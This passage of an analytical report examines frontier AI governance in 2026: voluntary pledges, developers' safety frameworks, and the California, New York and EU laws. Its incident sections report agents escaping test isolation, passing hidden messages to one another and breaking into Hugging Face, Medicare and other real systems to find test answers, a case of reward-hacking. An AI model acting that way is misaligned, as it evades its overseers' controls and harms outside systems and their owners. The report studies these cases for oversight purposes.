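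The Paris text goes further on shutdown than the 2023 commitments. Developers commit to being able to pause or stop their models during training and internal use as well as after release. The earlier stages matter because a model can do harm before any customer has it, as Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI found when models in testing reached outside systems. But the commitment covers only operations within the developer's control. Several signers publish model weights for anybody to download, and they can't switch off the copies. Users can also strip the safeguards from a downloaded model, but developers only "acknowledge the risk" of this.

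Governments also agreed to offer confidential channels for whistleblowers and recognised a need to clarify who is responsible for large-scale damage. All the signers agreed to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations in a standard format. If they do, researchers will be able to compare companies without searching through blog posts, which would remove one of the main weaknesses in the evidence on the 2023 pledges. The signers also committed to sharing information, reporting and early warning systems, and recognised the value of strengthening existing arrangements for reporting serious incidents. However, they set no deadlines for those reports and left open whether a new mechanism for cooperation would help.

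Stanciuc (2026), in *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call*, reports that CeSIA, a French AI safety group, considers the declaration too weak, and that the declaration contains no shared limits on risk. Two developers could therefore keep their pledges even if they found the same dangerous ability, disclosed it in the same format and made opposite decisions about release.

The Dumfries House Principles are broader still. They grew out of a meeting King Charles held in Scotland in September. The Ditchley Foundation, the British charity that ran the later talks, describes them as a framework of human values and limits, not a regulatory system (*Ditchley launches the Dumfries House Principles on AI*, 2026). They call for humans to keep responsibility for the most consequential decisions (The Straits Times, *King Charles and tech giants set out principles for human-centred AI*, 2026). Faisal's *King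 Charles Unveils 10 AI Rules Agreed With Google, Nvidia and OpenAI* (2026) notes that they have no list of signatories, so it would be hard to accuse a particular company of breaking them. The president of Britain's Royal Academy of Engineering welcomed the principles but said engineers still had to put them into practice, for example by making clear who is accountable at each stage of a system's life.

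### Arguments over another voluntary start

Pledges can respond to new dangers much faster than laws. The September accord included a clause on models that hack, less than three weeks after Anthropic reported its latest case of a model entering somebody else's system. Pledges also let companies try several ways of meeting an aim. Wang and colleagues add that companies can focus on the aim instead of on reducing their legal risk, and can follow one approach in countries with different laws. President Trump made a version of Leung's point about expertise, saying that outsiders would find it very hard to get into such complex models (Duball).

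Londono (2026), writing for the libertarian Cato Institute in *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, considers the accord in many ways a positive step towards a standard for self-regulation, though he thinks it leaves other questions open. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, told reporters that the accord was "a start" and not the only thing the companies would ever do, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic also called it a start. But David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, said the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety, which Basu read as a sign that Sacks considered the job done.

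The White House also presented the 2023 commitments as a first step and expected laws to follow. The 2026 accord says only that it may eventually make sense to turn its measures into law, and President Trump opposes federal legislation. A company that wants to avoid regulation could therefore sign the accord hoping to make a law seem less urgent. Nobody can tell from a signature whether a company has this motive. The accord would be more credible as a first step if it set a date by which the companies or Congress had to decide what to do next.

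Alex Pascal, who directs Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, argued that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers would reduce the risks, because the American public suffers the consequences of unsafe decisions. His criticism fits the race models, in which promises without penalties fail when developers gain by cheating. The resource experiments offer more support for pledges, since people often kept their word without penalties. But those people could see after every round whether somebody had cheated, while the public can't see the results of the accord's audits.

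The president described the accord as "morally binding" and named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA as agencies that could deal with misuse. Duball notes that he omitted the Federal Trade Commission. The commission acted against Facebook for breaking its privacy promises, so it would be an obvious candidate to act if a developer misled customers about its audits.

Voluntary pledges also leave out some companies and governments. Anthropic and OpenAI are the only companies that signed both the accord and the Paris Call. Google, Meta, and the US and Chinese governments did not sign the Paris Call. Microsoft did, but it isn't one of the six companies in the accord. A developer that dislikes one set of promises can sign another and still say it supports international cooperation on safety.

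### Follow-through by December 2026

Officials finished the federal review framework in August. By 10 September the White House had not published it, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Keeping the framework secret may protect details that would help attackers, but it also prevents outsiders from judging whether the tests are good or whether companies that claim to follow the framework do so.

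The Paris Call gained some signatures quickly. Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six states, and the Dutch list from the next day adds Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone. The Japanese developer Sakana AI is on the Canadian list but not the Dutch one. The Canadian text calls for urgent results in transparency, incident reporting and risk management, and the Dutch text and Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) add verification.

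A company's signature is weak evidence that it will keep its pledges, and the accord was less than ten weeks old in early December. But its wording suits the kind of scoring that Wang and colleagues used. Scorers could mark yes or no for whether each company has appointed an outside auditor, given that auditor access to models still in training, and set up a board committee that hears from the safety team directly. They could then ask harder questions, such as how many of the problems the auditor found were still there three months later. The companies could answer all of these without revealing how to build or attack a model. They could also publish the terms on which they hired the auditor, so that outsiders could see whether the most dangerous parts of their work were excluded from the audit.

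## Developers' own safety procedures in use

The September 2026 accord lets each company design its own controls, and the leading developers already had written policies for doing so. METR, a nonprofit group that evaluates AI models, proposed safety frameworks in 2023, and Anthropic adopted the first one in September 2023. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists twelve developers with published frameworks. Developers can rewrite their frameworks at any time, so the history of these documents is fairly direct evidence of how frontier developers govern themselves.

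### How a safety framework works

A framework starts with capability thresholds, which describe abilities that would make a model dangerous without extra protection. For example, one threshold in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) covers models that could significantly help people with a basic technical education make and use chemical or biological weapons. The developer then tests whether a model has reached the threshold. Tests can miss an ability, so a cautious developer adds protection when it can't rule out the danger.

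Reaching a threshold triggers safeguards. For the weapons threshold, Anthropic runs classifiers, programs that check users' requests and the model's answers and block dangerous material. It exempts only trusted users from these checks and pays outsiders who find ways around them. It also protects the model's weights against theft.

At Anthropic, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, an employee in charge of carrying out the policy, decide whether the safeguards are good enough. They then inform the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps choose the board. Frameworks can also contain exceptions, including some that depend on what rival companies do.

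| | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Version | 3.4, July 2026 | 2, April 2025 | 3.1, April 2026 |
| Main dangers | Chemical and biological weapons, sabotage by AI systems, automated research | Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, AI that improves itself | Severe risks defined by "Critical Capability Levels", with one category for misalignment and automated AI research |
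| Who decides | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer | Company leadership, advised by an internal safety group and overseen by a board committee | An internal body that must approve a safety case before wide release |
| Outside review | Required for a heavily redacted report on a model past the research threshold, or if the Trust asks | At OpenAI's discretion | Where required or appropriate |
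| Rivals' conduct | The strictest measures depend on it | OpenAI may adjust its requirements because of it | Security measures bring their full benefit only if the industry adopts them |

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires safeguards before release for models that reach "high" capability, and during development as well for those that reach "critical" capability. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) also sets capability levels at which a model could cause severe harm without extra protection. ConductAtlas, which tracks changes in company policies, reports that Google DeepMind admits some of its monitoring tools are still in development.

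In all three companies, insiders make the final decision. A review of the latest version of Google DeepMind's framework, *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, welcomes its stronger security standard but calls the new governance section thin and finds little accountability to outsiders.

Anthropic has more internal checks. At least 200 employees can read its risk reports in full. Staff can report violations anonymously, and the company promises not to use contracts to stop them from raising safety concerns in public. Anthropic also commissions an outside review about once a year, but the review covers only whether the company followed its procedures. A similar limit may explain why certification did little for the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme.

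### Revisions since 2023

GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* reports that Anthropic's first policy committed the company to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of danger.

The policy also set fairly detailed testing rules, some of which lasted only a year. For example, Anthropic had to test its models at least every three months and leave a sixfold safety margin between a tested model and a threshold. In October 2024 Anthropic disclosed several lapses. It had finished one round of tests three days late, left out some basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities, and run tests in one area that weren't designed to establish the safety margin. It judged that none of this had made its models meaningfully less safe.

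The new version extended the interval to six months and replaced the fixed margin with a general requirement. Anthropic explained that the shorter interval had forced its staff to rush, and that nobody could yet predict the right margin with confidence. Both reasons are plausible, and they support Schuett and colleagues' view that detailed testing rules can go out of date quickly. But the company also relaxed requirements it had just failed to meet. A regulator might have accepted the same changes, but Anthropic would have had to persuade it first.

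In another revision, made in May 2025, Anthropic decided that its security standard for models at the weapons threshold need not protect against theft by sophisticated insiders. It argued that the danger came mainly from many users getting round the safeguards, and that few employees would be able to steal a model.

OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework in April 2025. Fortune's *OpenAI updated its safety framework* (2025) reports that the company stopped treating mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk and planned to address them through its rules for users instead. In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) published a document on how its practices fit new laws in California and the European Union, and said the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation. Google DeepMind has published four versions of its own framework since May 2024.

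Anthropic made its biggest revision in February 2026, when it replaced the promise to pause with plans it expects to carry out whatever its rivals do and stricter recommendations for the whole industry. Anthropic says it "cannot commit to following" those recommendations alone.

Anthropic said it gave up the unconditional promise because of a collective action problem. If one careful developer paused while others continued, it argued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and the careful developer would lose its ability to do safety research and advance the public benefit. Askell and colleagues make a similar argument. Anthropic added that this situation had not yet arisen, so it was acting in anticipation.

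The same revision now requires the company to publish a risk report every three to six months, describing the dangers of its models, its safeguards and its reasons for going ahead. The company also maintains a public roadmap of dated safety goals. These are targets rather than firm commitments, but outsiders can see whether the company meets them. In February, for instance, Anthropic set a goal of building an internal system that could find ways round its safeguards at least as well as all the participants in its public reward scheme combined. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*, it completed the work on 6 October, almost three months early. Anthropic graded its own result, but the goal was specific enough for an outside auditor to check.

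### Clauses tied to rivals' conduct

According to OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company may adjust its requirements if another developer releases a high-risk model without comparable safeguards. It would first confirm that the danger had really changed, announce the adjustment, and judge that it didn't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It would also keep its safeguards at a more protective level.

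The argument depends on marginal risk, the danger a model adds to what people can already do with other models. If a rival's unprotected model gives useful help with an attack, a second model with the same ability may add little danger. It could still add some, because the rival might later repair or withdraw its model, or attackers might use the two together. OpenAI would decide for itself whether it had met the conditions, though its promise to announce a change at least gives outsiders a chance to object. The news report *OpenAI may ‘adjust’ its safeguards if rivals release ‘high-risk’ AI* (2025) connected the clause with growing commercial pressure to release models quickly.

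Anthropic's policy contains three promises that depend on competitors. The first two concern "highly capable" models, meaning those that cross its threshold for automated AI research.

| Situation | Anthropic's promise | Will it delay if necessary? |
|---|---|---|
| It has such a model, or soon will, and clear evidence that no competitor is close | Require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | Yes, while it believes it has a significant lead |
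| It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong safety argument | Match or exceed those competitors' overall protection | Yes |
| It has strong evidence that a competitor uses a significantly better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it | Not necessarily |

The first two promises do not apply in a close race against even one careless rival, the situation that originally worried Anthropic. The company can still choose to pause, and says it would strongly consider doing so. If it relies heavily on its rivals' risks to justify going ahead, it must explain the comparison in its risk report and get approval from both the board and the Trust, which makes the exception harder to use quietly.

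The companies' clauses resemble the strategy that did well in Han and colleagues' model, which was to be careful only with partners who had committed to safety. But the teams in the model knew who had committed, and those that broke their commitments faced a sanction. Real developers have to judge each other's safeguards from outside. If each waits for strong evidence that all the others are careful, they may all end up less careful than they would like.

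A common legal minimum would remove some of this uncertainty. Anthropic similarly writes in its own policy that the best way to put its industry-wide recommendations into practice is probably for third parties to govern all relevant developers and judge their safety arguments. It suggests that auditors and standards bodies could do some of this voluntarily in the meantime.

### Anthropic's threshold for automated research

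Anthropic treats AI that speeds up AI research as a danger in its own right, because other dangerous abilities could arrive sooner. Its policy's threshold is met if Anthropic builds models that could replace all its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost, or if it comes to "observe or expect" AI capabilities improving at twice the normal rate.

Doubling the rate means making two years' progress in one, so models that would normally become nine times better in a year on some measure would have to become 81 times better. Automated research must also plausibly account for much of the increase, and the trend must seem likely to lead to even faster progress.

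In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey about how people used its model. METR thought the survey provided little evidence about the level of risk because of its small sample and the way it framed its questions.

The next risk report, in August, put the acceleration at less than a factor of two. METR read a private version along with other confidential data. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from the private report's figures and thought the public version understated the acceleration. "Less than two" was consistent with 1.97, but a reader could easily have assumed a factor well below two.

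METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the models Anthropic had on 15 July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Zinner notes that most of the relevant researchers at both METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking the models hadn't.

Anthropic had also revised the threshold on 8 July, a week before that cut-off date, so that steady or slowing progress wouldn't count, even if the company estimated that progress would have been far slower without AI. It wanted the threshold to capture the start of self-reinforcing progress, and admitted that this had been hard to define. The company made the change publicly and had a reason for it, but it redefined the threshold shortly before reporting whether it had crossed it.

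In a broader assessment published alongside its November review, METR estimated that Anthropic's capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, and that AI probably accounted for most of the acceleration. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) gives the range of uncertainty as roughly 1.3 to 3 times. Anthropic's threshold of two times falls inside that range, so a careful evaluator with good access could still reasonably conclude either that the threshold had been met or that it had not.

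The company's own statements changed within weeks. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public, and so had to file a document describing its risks to investors. Zinner compared three versions:

- On 26 October, Anthropic warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened.
- On 2 November, it added that this had already occurred in the past.
- On 10 November, it said that it had met the threshold, "based on what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress.

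In a document published on 9 November, the day before the last filing, Anthropic said it didn't consider its newest released model, Mythos 5.2, to have met the threshold. As Zinner observes, both statements can be true, because one is about a single model and the other is about where the research is heading. Acting on expectations also makes sense for safety, because a company that waits for measurements of finished models may start its precautions after the faster research has already happened.

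Forecasts are harder for outsiders to check, however. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". That is a safety reason as well as a commercial one, since publishing a faster research method could speed up the race among developers. The redactions leave readers relying on METR's judgement, although METR was free to state its main conclusions about risk and disclose that there were redactions.

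METR has not always had such good terms. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which covers another part of the August report, was based only on the company's internal version, and Anthropic could have vetoed its publication. Anthropic redacted nothing, and the reviewers kept their conclusions. But even an unused veto weakens an outside review, because readers can't know whether an unfavourable review would have appeared.

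Anthropic did not consider its August models to be past the research threshold, so its policy didn't automatically require an outside review of that report. Without METR's access, the public wouldn't have learned how close the company's figures were to two. But this is a single case of a company that let evaluators in, so it doesn't show how often developers understate a danger. A developer that admits no evaluators can't be caught in the same way.

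Meeting the threshold did not require Anthropic to stop. Its policy calls for ambitious security research, detailed logs of all critical development work, systematic tests for misalignment, and risk reports with outside review. Some of this was under way by November. The security projects had started by April, and the system for testing safeguards was finished. Anthropic said it was still evaluating the implications.

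Several of Anthropic's stronger promises apply to a "highly capable" model, but it is unclear when they begin if the company expects such a model and hasn't yet built it. For example, the promise to delay covers a model that Anthropic "will imminently develop", but only if no competitor is close behind. The filing doesn't name the future models or give a date for them. A regulator that wanted the threshold to trigger a fixed duty would have to specify when that duty begins.

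### OpenAI and the Hugging Face intrusion

In the main 2026 case involving OpenAI, its procedures failed during a safety test. In July its models broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was measuring how well AI agents, models that carry out long tasks with software tools, could exploit security flaws. It had weakened their usual safeguards to find the limits of their abilities, but meant to keep them off the internet.

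According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the agents found ways to leave messages for one another on a shared internal service and to reach the internet through it. They then looked for the answers to their test on other companies' systems. The table combines OpenAI's account with Sabin's *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out* (2026).

| Date | Event |
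|---|---|
| Late May | An OpenAI team sees an agent using the improvised message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert, and on-call staff decide not to stop the test |
| 4–8 July | The shared service fails under the agents' activity. The security team rebuilds it, tests resume, and agents reach the internet again |
| From 10 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's systems |
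| 16 July | Hugging Face announces an intrusion |
| 19–21 July | A new alert leads OpenAI to investigate. It traces the intrusion to its own models, then tells Hugging Face and the public |
| 26 August | OpenAI publishes a full technical report, and METR and Redwood Research, another safety organisation, publish their own |

The agents ran their own programs on 41 of Hugging Face's servers and downloaded four private collections of code. They also got into OpenAI's internal systems, where they could read 956 stored secrets such as passwords and access keys. OpenAI says its customers' data and its products were unaffected.

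OpenAI traced the behaviour partly to training, which had sometimes rewarded models for getting an answer by an unintended route. Such rewards can teach models to do it again. The test also gave the agents little reason to give up. It had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board during the incident.

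OpenAI had isolated test environments, monitoring tools, staff on call who could stop a test, and a security team that responded to incidents. These procedures failed partly because information didn't reach the right people. The leaders who handled the July outage didn't know about the message board, although another team had seen agents using it in May. The Piper Alpha disaster began with a similar failure of communication between two crews.

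A requirement to have a monitoring plan would probably not have prevented the intrusion, since OpenAI had monitoring and received an alert about two weeks earlier. A detailed rule requiring staff to stop every test in which an agent reached the internet without permission might have worked better, because OpenAI would then have stopped this test in May. But such a rule would also stop many tests over harmless faults, so developers would learn less about their models' abilities.

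The Preparedness Framework didn't settle the matter either. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism*, whose author discloses that his fiancé works at Anthropic, reports that some safety experts thought the intrusion meant OpenAI's models had reached the critical level for cyberattacks. OpenAI announced on 7 August that it couldn't rule out critical capability, but it was referring to Astra, a model it had not yet released. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) bases this assessment on tests from the preceding days and experts' judgments. For models at the critical level, the framework requires safeguards during development, which is when the July intrusion took place. A framework that ties most precautions to release would have little effect on a research model the company never plans to release.

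OpenAI disclosed the incident quickly once it understood what had happened, two days after the alert of 19 July, though Hugging Face had already found and contained the intrusion. In its first account, OpenAI (2026) described one of the models as "pre-release". A week later, the company clarified that it was a research prototype never intended for release. Other AI executives pressed for more detail, and Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI promised a full report without giving a date. The warning signs from May and June appeared in that report, five weeks after the first disclosure.

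OpenAI also took the research model out of use, delayed some training, built more isolated test environments, restricted internet access and used more computing power to monitor its models' reasoning. It delayed Astra's release and acknowledged that its new controls slowed research. A leading developer can therefore put safety ahead of speed without a legal order, at least after a public failure. But Alabama's attorney general had begun an investigation by late August, and other states had asked the company to keep its documents, so legal pressure may have influenced what followed.

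### Warnings from staff

In September, the *New York Times* reported that two OpenAI employees had warned in emails that the company wasn't properly monitoring its newest models during testing. Executives replied that the tests had to go ahead as quickly as possible so that the models could come out on time. Workers told the newspaper that OpenAI added no security measures in response. Marcus (2026) reproduces part of the story in *OpenAI was warned, months before the Hugging Face incident*.

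OpenAI had given a milder account in August, writing that with hindsight some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response". If the report describes the emails fairly, hindsight is a weaker excuse, because somebody had raised the general problem beforehand. The emails don't show that the executives knew agents were reaching the internet.

Marcus, a prominent critic of the AI industry, blames greed. The reported reply fits the race models, but a company with no close rivals would also have release dates, and managers in many industries dismiss warnings that turn out to be right. The research model that did most of the damage wasn't due for release. The emails and the technical report can't establish whether competition caused the decision, because they can't show what OpenAI's executives would have done without it.

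The case more strongly supports a narrower point about enforcement. The employees had the expertise that Leung said companies could offer, and they used it, but the people they had to persuade were also responsible for meeting the deadline. A channel to a regulator or an independent board committee would have given them someone else to tell. Anthropic's policy lets staff report violations to more than one person, including a board member if the complaint concerns the Responsible Scaling Officer. Such a channel is useful only if whoever receives the warning can stop the test.

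### Incidents at Anthropic, and the Medicare breach

Between 30 July and 9 September, Anthropic disclosed four similar failures, in which Claude models entered real outside systems during cybersecurity tests (*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, 2026). The testers had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had left the models connected to the internet. In one case, a model uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic judged that the models had misbehaved by pursuing their tasks recklessly and discounting evidence that their surroundings were real. It found no attempt at concealment in these four cases.

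The first disclosure after OpenAI's came nine days later. OpenAI's admission may have prompted the other company to check its own tests, which would be an advantage of openness that most models of the AI race leave out. Meta also disclosed that a model had broken into a real system during testing. At least two seemingly careful companies had evidently made the same kind of mistake, relying on a test environment that wasn't fully isolated, so the problem wasn't peculiar to OpenAI's managers. A shared technical standard could help, for instance by requiring someone to confirm before each run that the outside connection is closed.

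In another OpenAI case, an agent breached an Australian portal for data from Medicare, the public health insurance scheme, in June. The Australian government did not learn of it until September. Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) reports that the prime minister considered the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

On 28 July, between those dates, OpenAI said that its review so far had found no other activity as severe or extensive as the Hugging Face intrusion. That could be true even if OpenAI already knew about the portal breach, which may have been smaller. But a smaller breach can still matter a great deal to the government whose system it affects, and the disclosure came too late to help the Australian government protect the portal. It is unclear from the dates alone whether OpenAI found the breach late or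 found it early and waited to disclose it.

By mid-October OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaviour by its agents, most of them from May or June, according to Fortune's *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (2026). Calculating a failure rate from that number would require knowing how many tests and tasks the agents ran and how many of them the company checked. Published incidents are also a poor basis for ranking developers, because a company that searches its records thoroughly will look worse than one that doesn't search. Some AI laws now set a deadline for reporting incidents, which makes it harder for a company to withhold one it knows about but does much less to reveal those its monitoring never detected.

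## AI safety laws in force and proposals for a US federal law

California's frontier AI law, SB 53, already set a deadline for reporting serious AI incidents when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. In *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*, Constantin (2026) reports that the law's disclosure and enforcement rules didn't cover the intrusion. In August OpenAI, which had once opposed the law, asked California to extend it to models still in training or testing.

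California's SB 53 and the European Union's AI Act already bind frontier developers, and New York's RAISE Act will do so from 1 January 2027. All three mostly let developers set their own safety procedures. California considered a much stricter law before passing SB 53.

### The bill that California rejected

State senator Scott Wiener wrote both SB 53 and its predecessor, SB 1047. SB 1047 would have given developers a high-level duty not to release a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as mass casualties.

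According to CSIS, the bill would also have required developers to be able to shut down a model and its derivatives completely, and required companies that rent out computing power to check who their customers were. Experts told CSIS that even firm European supporters of AI safety would have thought the bill too burdensome at the time.

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024. He objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models and so might give the public a false sense of security, since smaller ones might become "equally or even more dangerous". He then commissioned a report from outside experts, which in June 2025 emphasised transparency, outside testing and protection for whistleblowers. Wiener's second bill followed much of that advice, and Newsom signed it in September 2025.

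Anthropic supported SB 53, according to a California State Assembly analysis published before the bill passed. Two industry groups opposed the bill, and three others, including the state's Chamber of Commerce, opposed it unless amended. Legislators added a requirement for outside evaluation in July 2025 but removed it before the final vote. The shutdown requirement did not return in SB 53 or in any of the newer state bills that CSIS compared.

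### California's law in detail

SB 53 took effect on 1 January 2026, according to the law firm Alston & Bird. The enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025), defines a frontier developer as one that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ operations, including those used in later fine-tuning. Most of the duties apply only to "large" frontier developers, those with revenue above $500 million in the previous year.

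A large developer must write, publish and comply with a safety framework, and review it every year. The framework must describe how the developer approaches ten subjects, including capability thresholds, safeguards, the security of model weights and the risks of using models internally. If the developer breaks its framework, the attorney general can sue for up to $1 million per violation.

This is almost purely management-based regulation, but the law does list the dangers the company must consider: a model giving expert help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, committing serious crimes or cyberattacks without meaningful human oversight, or evading control. A developer therefore can't satisfy the law with a plan that covers only cyberattacks.

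But the law sets no minimum standard for developers' precautions. The legislature's findings say that safety "will depend in part on frontier developers taking due care", but the law creates no duty to take due care. For example, a large developer must describe how it approaches the use of outside evaluators, but could arguably comply by writing that it rarely uses them. This makes the quality of the frameworks more important. CSIS cites a 2025 index by the Future of Life Institute, a campaign group, which found that only three of seven companies reported substantive testing for dangerous capabilities linked to large-scale risks such as bioterrorism.

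A developer can also change its framework without anyone's approval, but it must publish any material change and its justification within 30 days. Anthropic's decision to give up its unconditional promise to pause would have been lawful under this rule, provided that the company explained it in time. The rule does stop a developer from quietly dropping a precaution, and it lets critics compare the new framework with the old one.

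The reporting rules are more detailed. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule of its own choosing, a large developer must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models. All frontier developers have 15 days to report a "critical safety incident" after discovering it, or 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The law recognises four kinds:

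- Somebody gains access to a model's weights, changes them or steals them without permission, and this results in death or injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm. A risk counts as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do more than $1 billion of damage.
- A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

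If a foreign spy service copied a model's weights and nobody was hurt, the theft would not fall under the first kind. The Hugging Face intrusion injured nobody and apparently did far less than $1 billion of damage. The fourth kind comes closest to covering that intrusion, but the agents were mainly attacking other companies' systems, and a developer could dispute whether they had deceived it and whether catastrophe had become more likely.

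Smaller frontier developers must also report incidents, but the Act's fines apply only to large developers. A start-up that concealed a fatal incident would break the Act but could not be fined under it, although the state could still try to use other laws.

SB 53 also protects whistleblowers who report dangers or violations. A developer can't punish employees who manage catastrophic risks for telling the attorney general or federal authorities that such a risk poses a substantial danger. Large developers must provide an anonymous internal reporting channel, tell the employee who made the report each month what they have done, and share reports with their directors at least once a quarter. Quarterly sharing would be too slow for a case like Hugging Face, where less than two weeks passed between the June alert and the July attack.

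### New York's additions

New York's governor signed the RAISE Act in December 2025 on the understanding that the legislature would revise it, and she signed the revised version in March 2026. *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026), by the law firm DWT, explains that the revision aligned the Act with California's law. The two laws have the same thresholds, ten subjects, and definitions of catastrophe and incident. Legislators also removed the original bill's requirement for outside evaluation and its whistleblower protections.

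New York and California differ mainly on the role of the regulator. New York State Senate's *S. 8828* creates an office within the state's Department of Financial Services and authorises it to make rules. The office can consider requiring further reports or publications, and large developers must register with it and share its running costs. A developer needs the office's agreement to report on the risks of internal use less often than every three months, whereas in California the developer chooses its own schedule.

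New York also has a shorter deadline, requiring developers to report an incident within 72 hours of determining that it has happened or learning enough to reasonably believe it has. The second condition makes it harder for a company to delay its report by putting off an internal conclusion. Whether 72 hours is better than 15 days depends on the incident. A quick report lets officials warn others, but staff who are still trying to contain an attack may have little reliable information to send. New York lets developers amend their first report, which solves much of this problem.

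The attorney general can seek fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one. As in California, these fines apply only to large developers. The Act gives private citizens no right to sue over a violation.

A regulator with rulemaking power could eventually turn a duty to plan into a more demanding one. New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), a bill by Senator Andrew Gounardes introduced in May, would order the office to set minimum standards for developers' frameworks by July 2028 and review them every year. The standards would have to prevent "unreasonable levels of catastrophic risk". The bill's approach is close to the gradual one that Schuett and colleagues recommended, and it would give the office more than a year after the RAISE Act takes effect to find people who can write such standards.

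### The European Union's two layers

The EU's AI Act covers more models than the American laws. Its heaviest duties apply to general-purpose models "with systemic risk", and it presumes that any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations belongs in this category. The European AI Office can also designate a model below that threshold if it considers the model dangerous enough. In May 2026, CSIS used estimates by the research group Epoch AI to count three known models above the American threshold and about fifteen more between the EU and American thresholds. Developers seldom publish how much computation they use for training, so the true numbers may be higher.

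Developers of these models must also evaluate them, assess and reduce their risks, protect them with adequate cybersecurity and report serious incidents. The Act states these duties broadly. It covers more kinds of harm than the American laws do, including large-scale manipulation and violations of fundamental rights.

The details are in the Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted with comments from companies and civil society. Signing is voluntary, but the Act's duties also apply to developers that don't sign, which must show compliance in some other way. By contrast, a company can avoid the commitments in an American pledge by not signing it.

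The Code requires outside evaluation unless the model is similar to one already considered safe or the developer can't find suitable experts. Companies complained that even with these exceptions, the requirement went beyond the Act. The exception for developers who can't find experts reflects a shortage of them, but it also gives developers little reason to look hard.

The Code's deadlines for reporting incidents depend on the harm. Developers have two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment. An intrusion like the one at Hugging Face would fit the cybersecurity category much better than any of California's. But the EU's duties apply to developers that put models on the European market, and it's less clear how they apply to a research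 prototype meant only for internal use.

As adopted in 2024, the Act applied these duties from August 2025 and gave the European Commission the power to enforce them from August 2026. Fines can reach 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a developer with annual revenue of $20 billion, the maximum fine would be $600 million under the Act, compared with $1 million per violation in California, or 0.005% of revenue.

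| Provision | Type | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | EU (AI Act and Code) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Detailed rule | Models above 10²⁶ operations, with most duties only for developers above $500 million in revenue | The same, if the model is developed, deployed or operating in New York | Models above 10²⁵ operations, and others the AI Office designates |
| Safety framework | Management-based | Developer writes, publishes and must obey it | The same | Developers that sign the Code write and follow one |
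| Reducing risk | High-level duty (EU only) | No duty beyond the framework | No duty beyond the framework | Developer must assess and reduce systemic risks |
| Honesty about risks | High-level duty (US states) | No materially false or misleading statements | The same | Duties to document and report |
| Reporting incidents | Detailed rule | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 2 to 15 days under the Code |
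| Outside evaluation | Management-based in the US, detailed rule in the Code | Developer describes its approach and how far it used outsiders | The same | Required by the Code, with two exceptions |
| Highest fine | | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million per violation | 3% of turnover or €15 million |
| Start | | January 2026 | January 2027 | August 2025, with enforcement from August 2026 |

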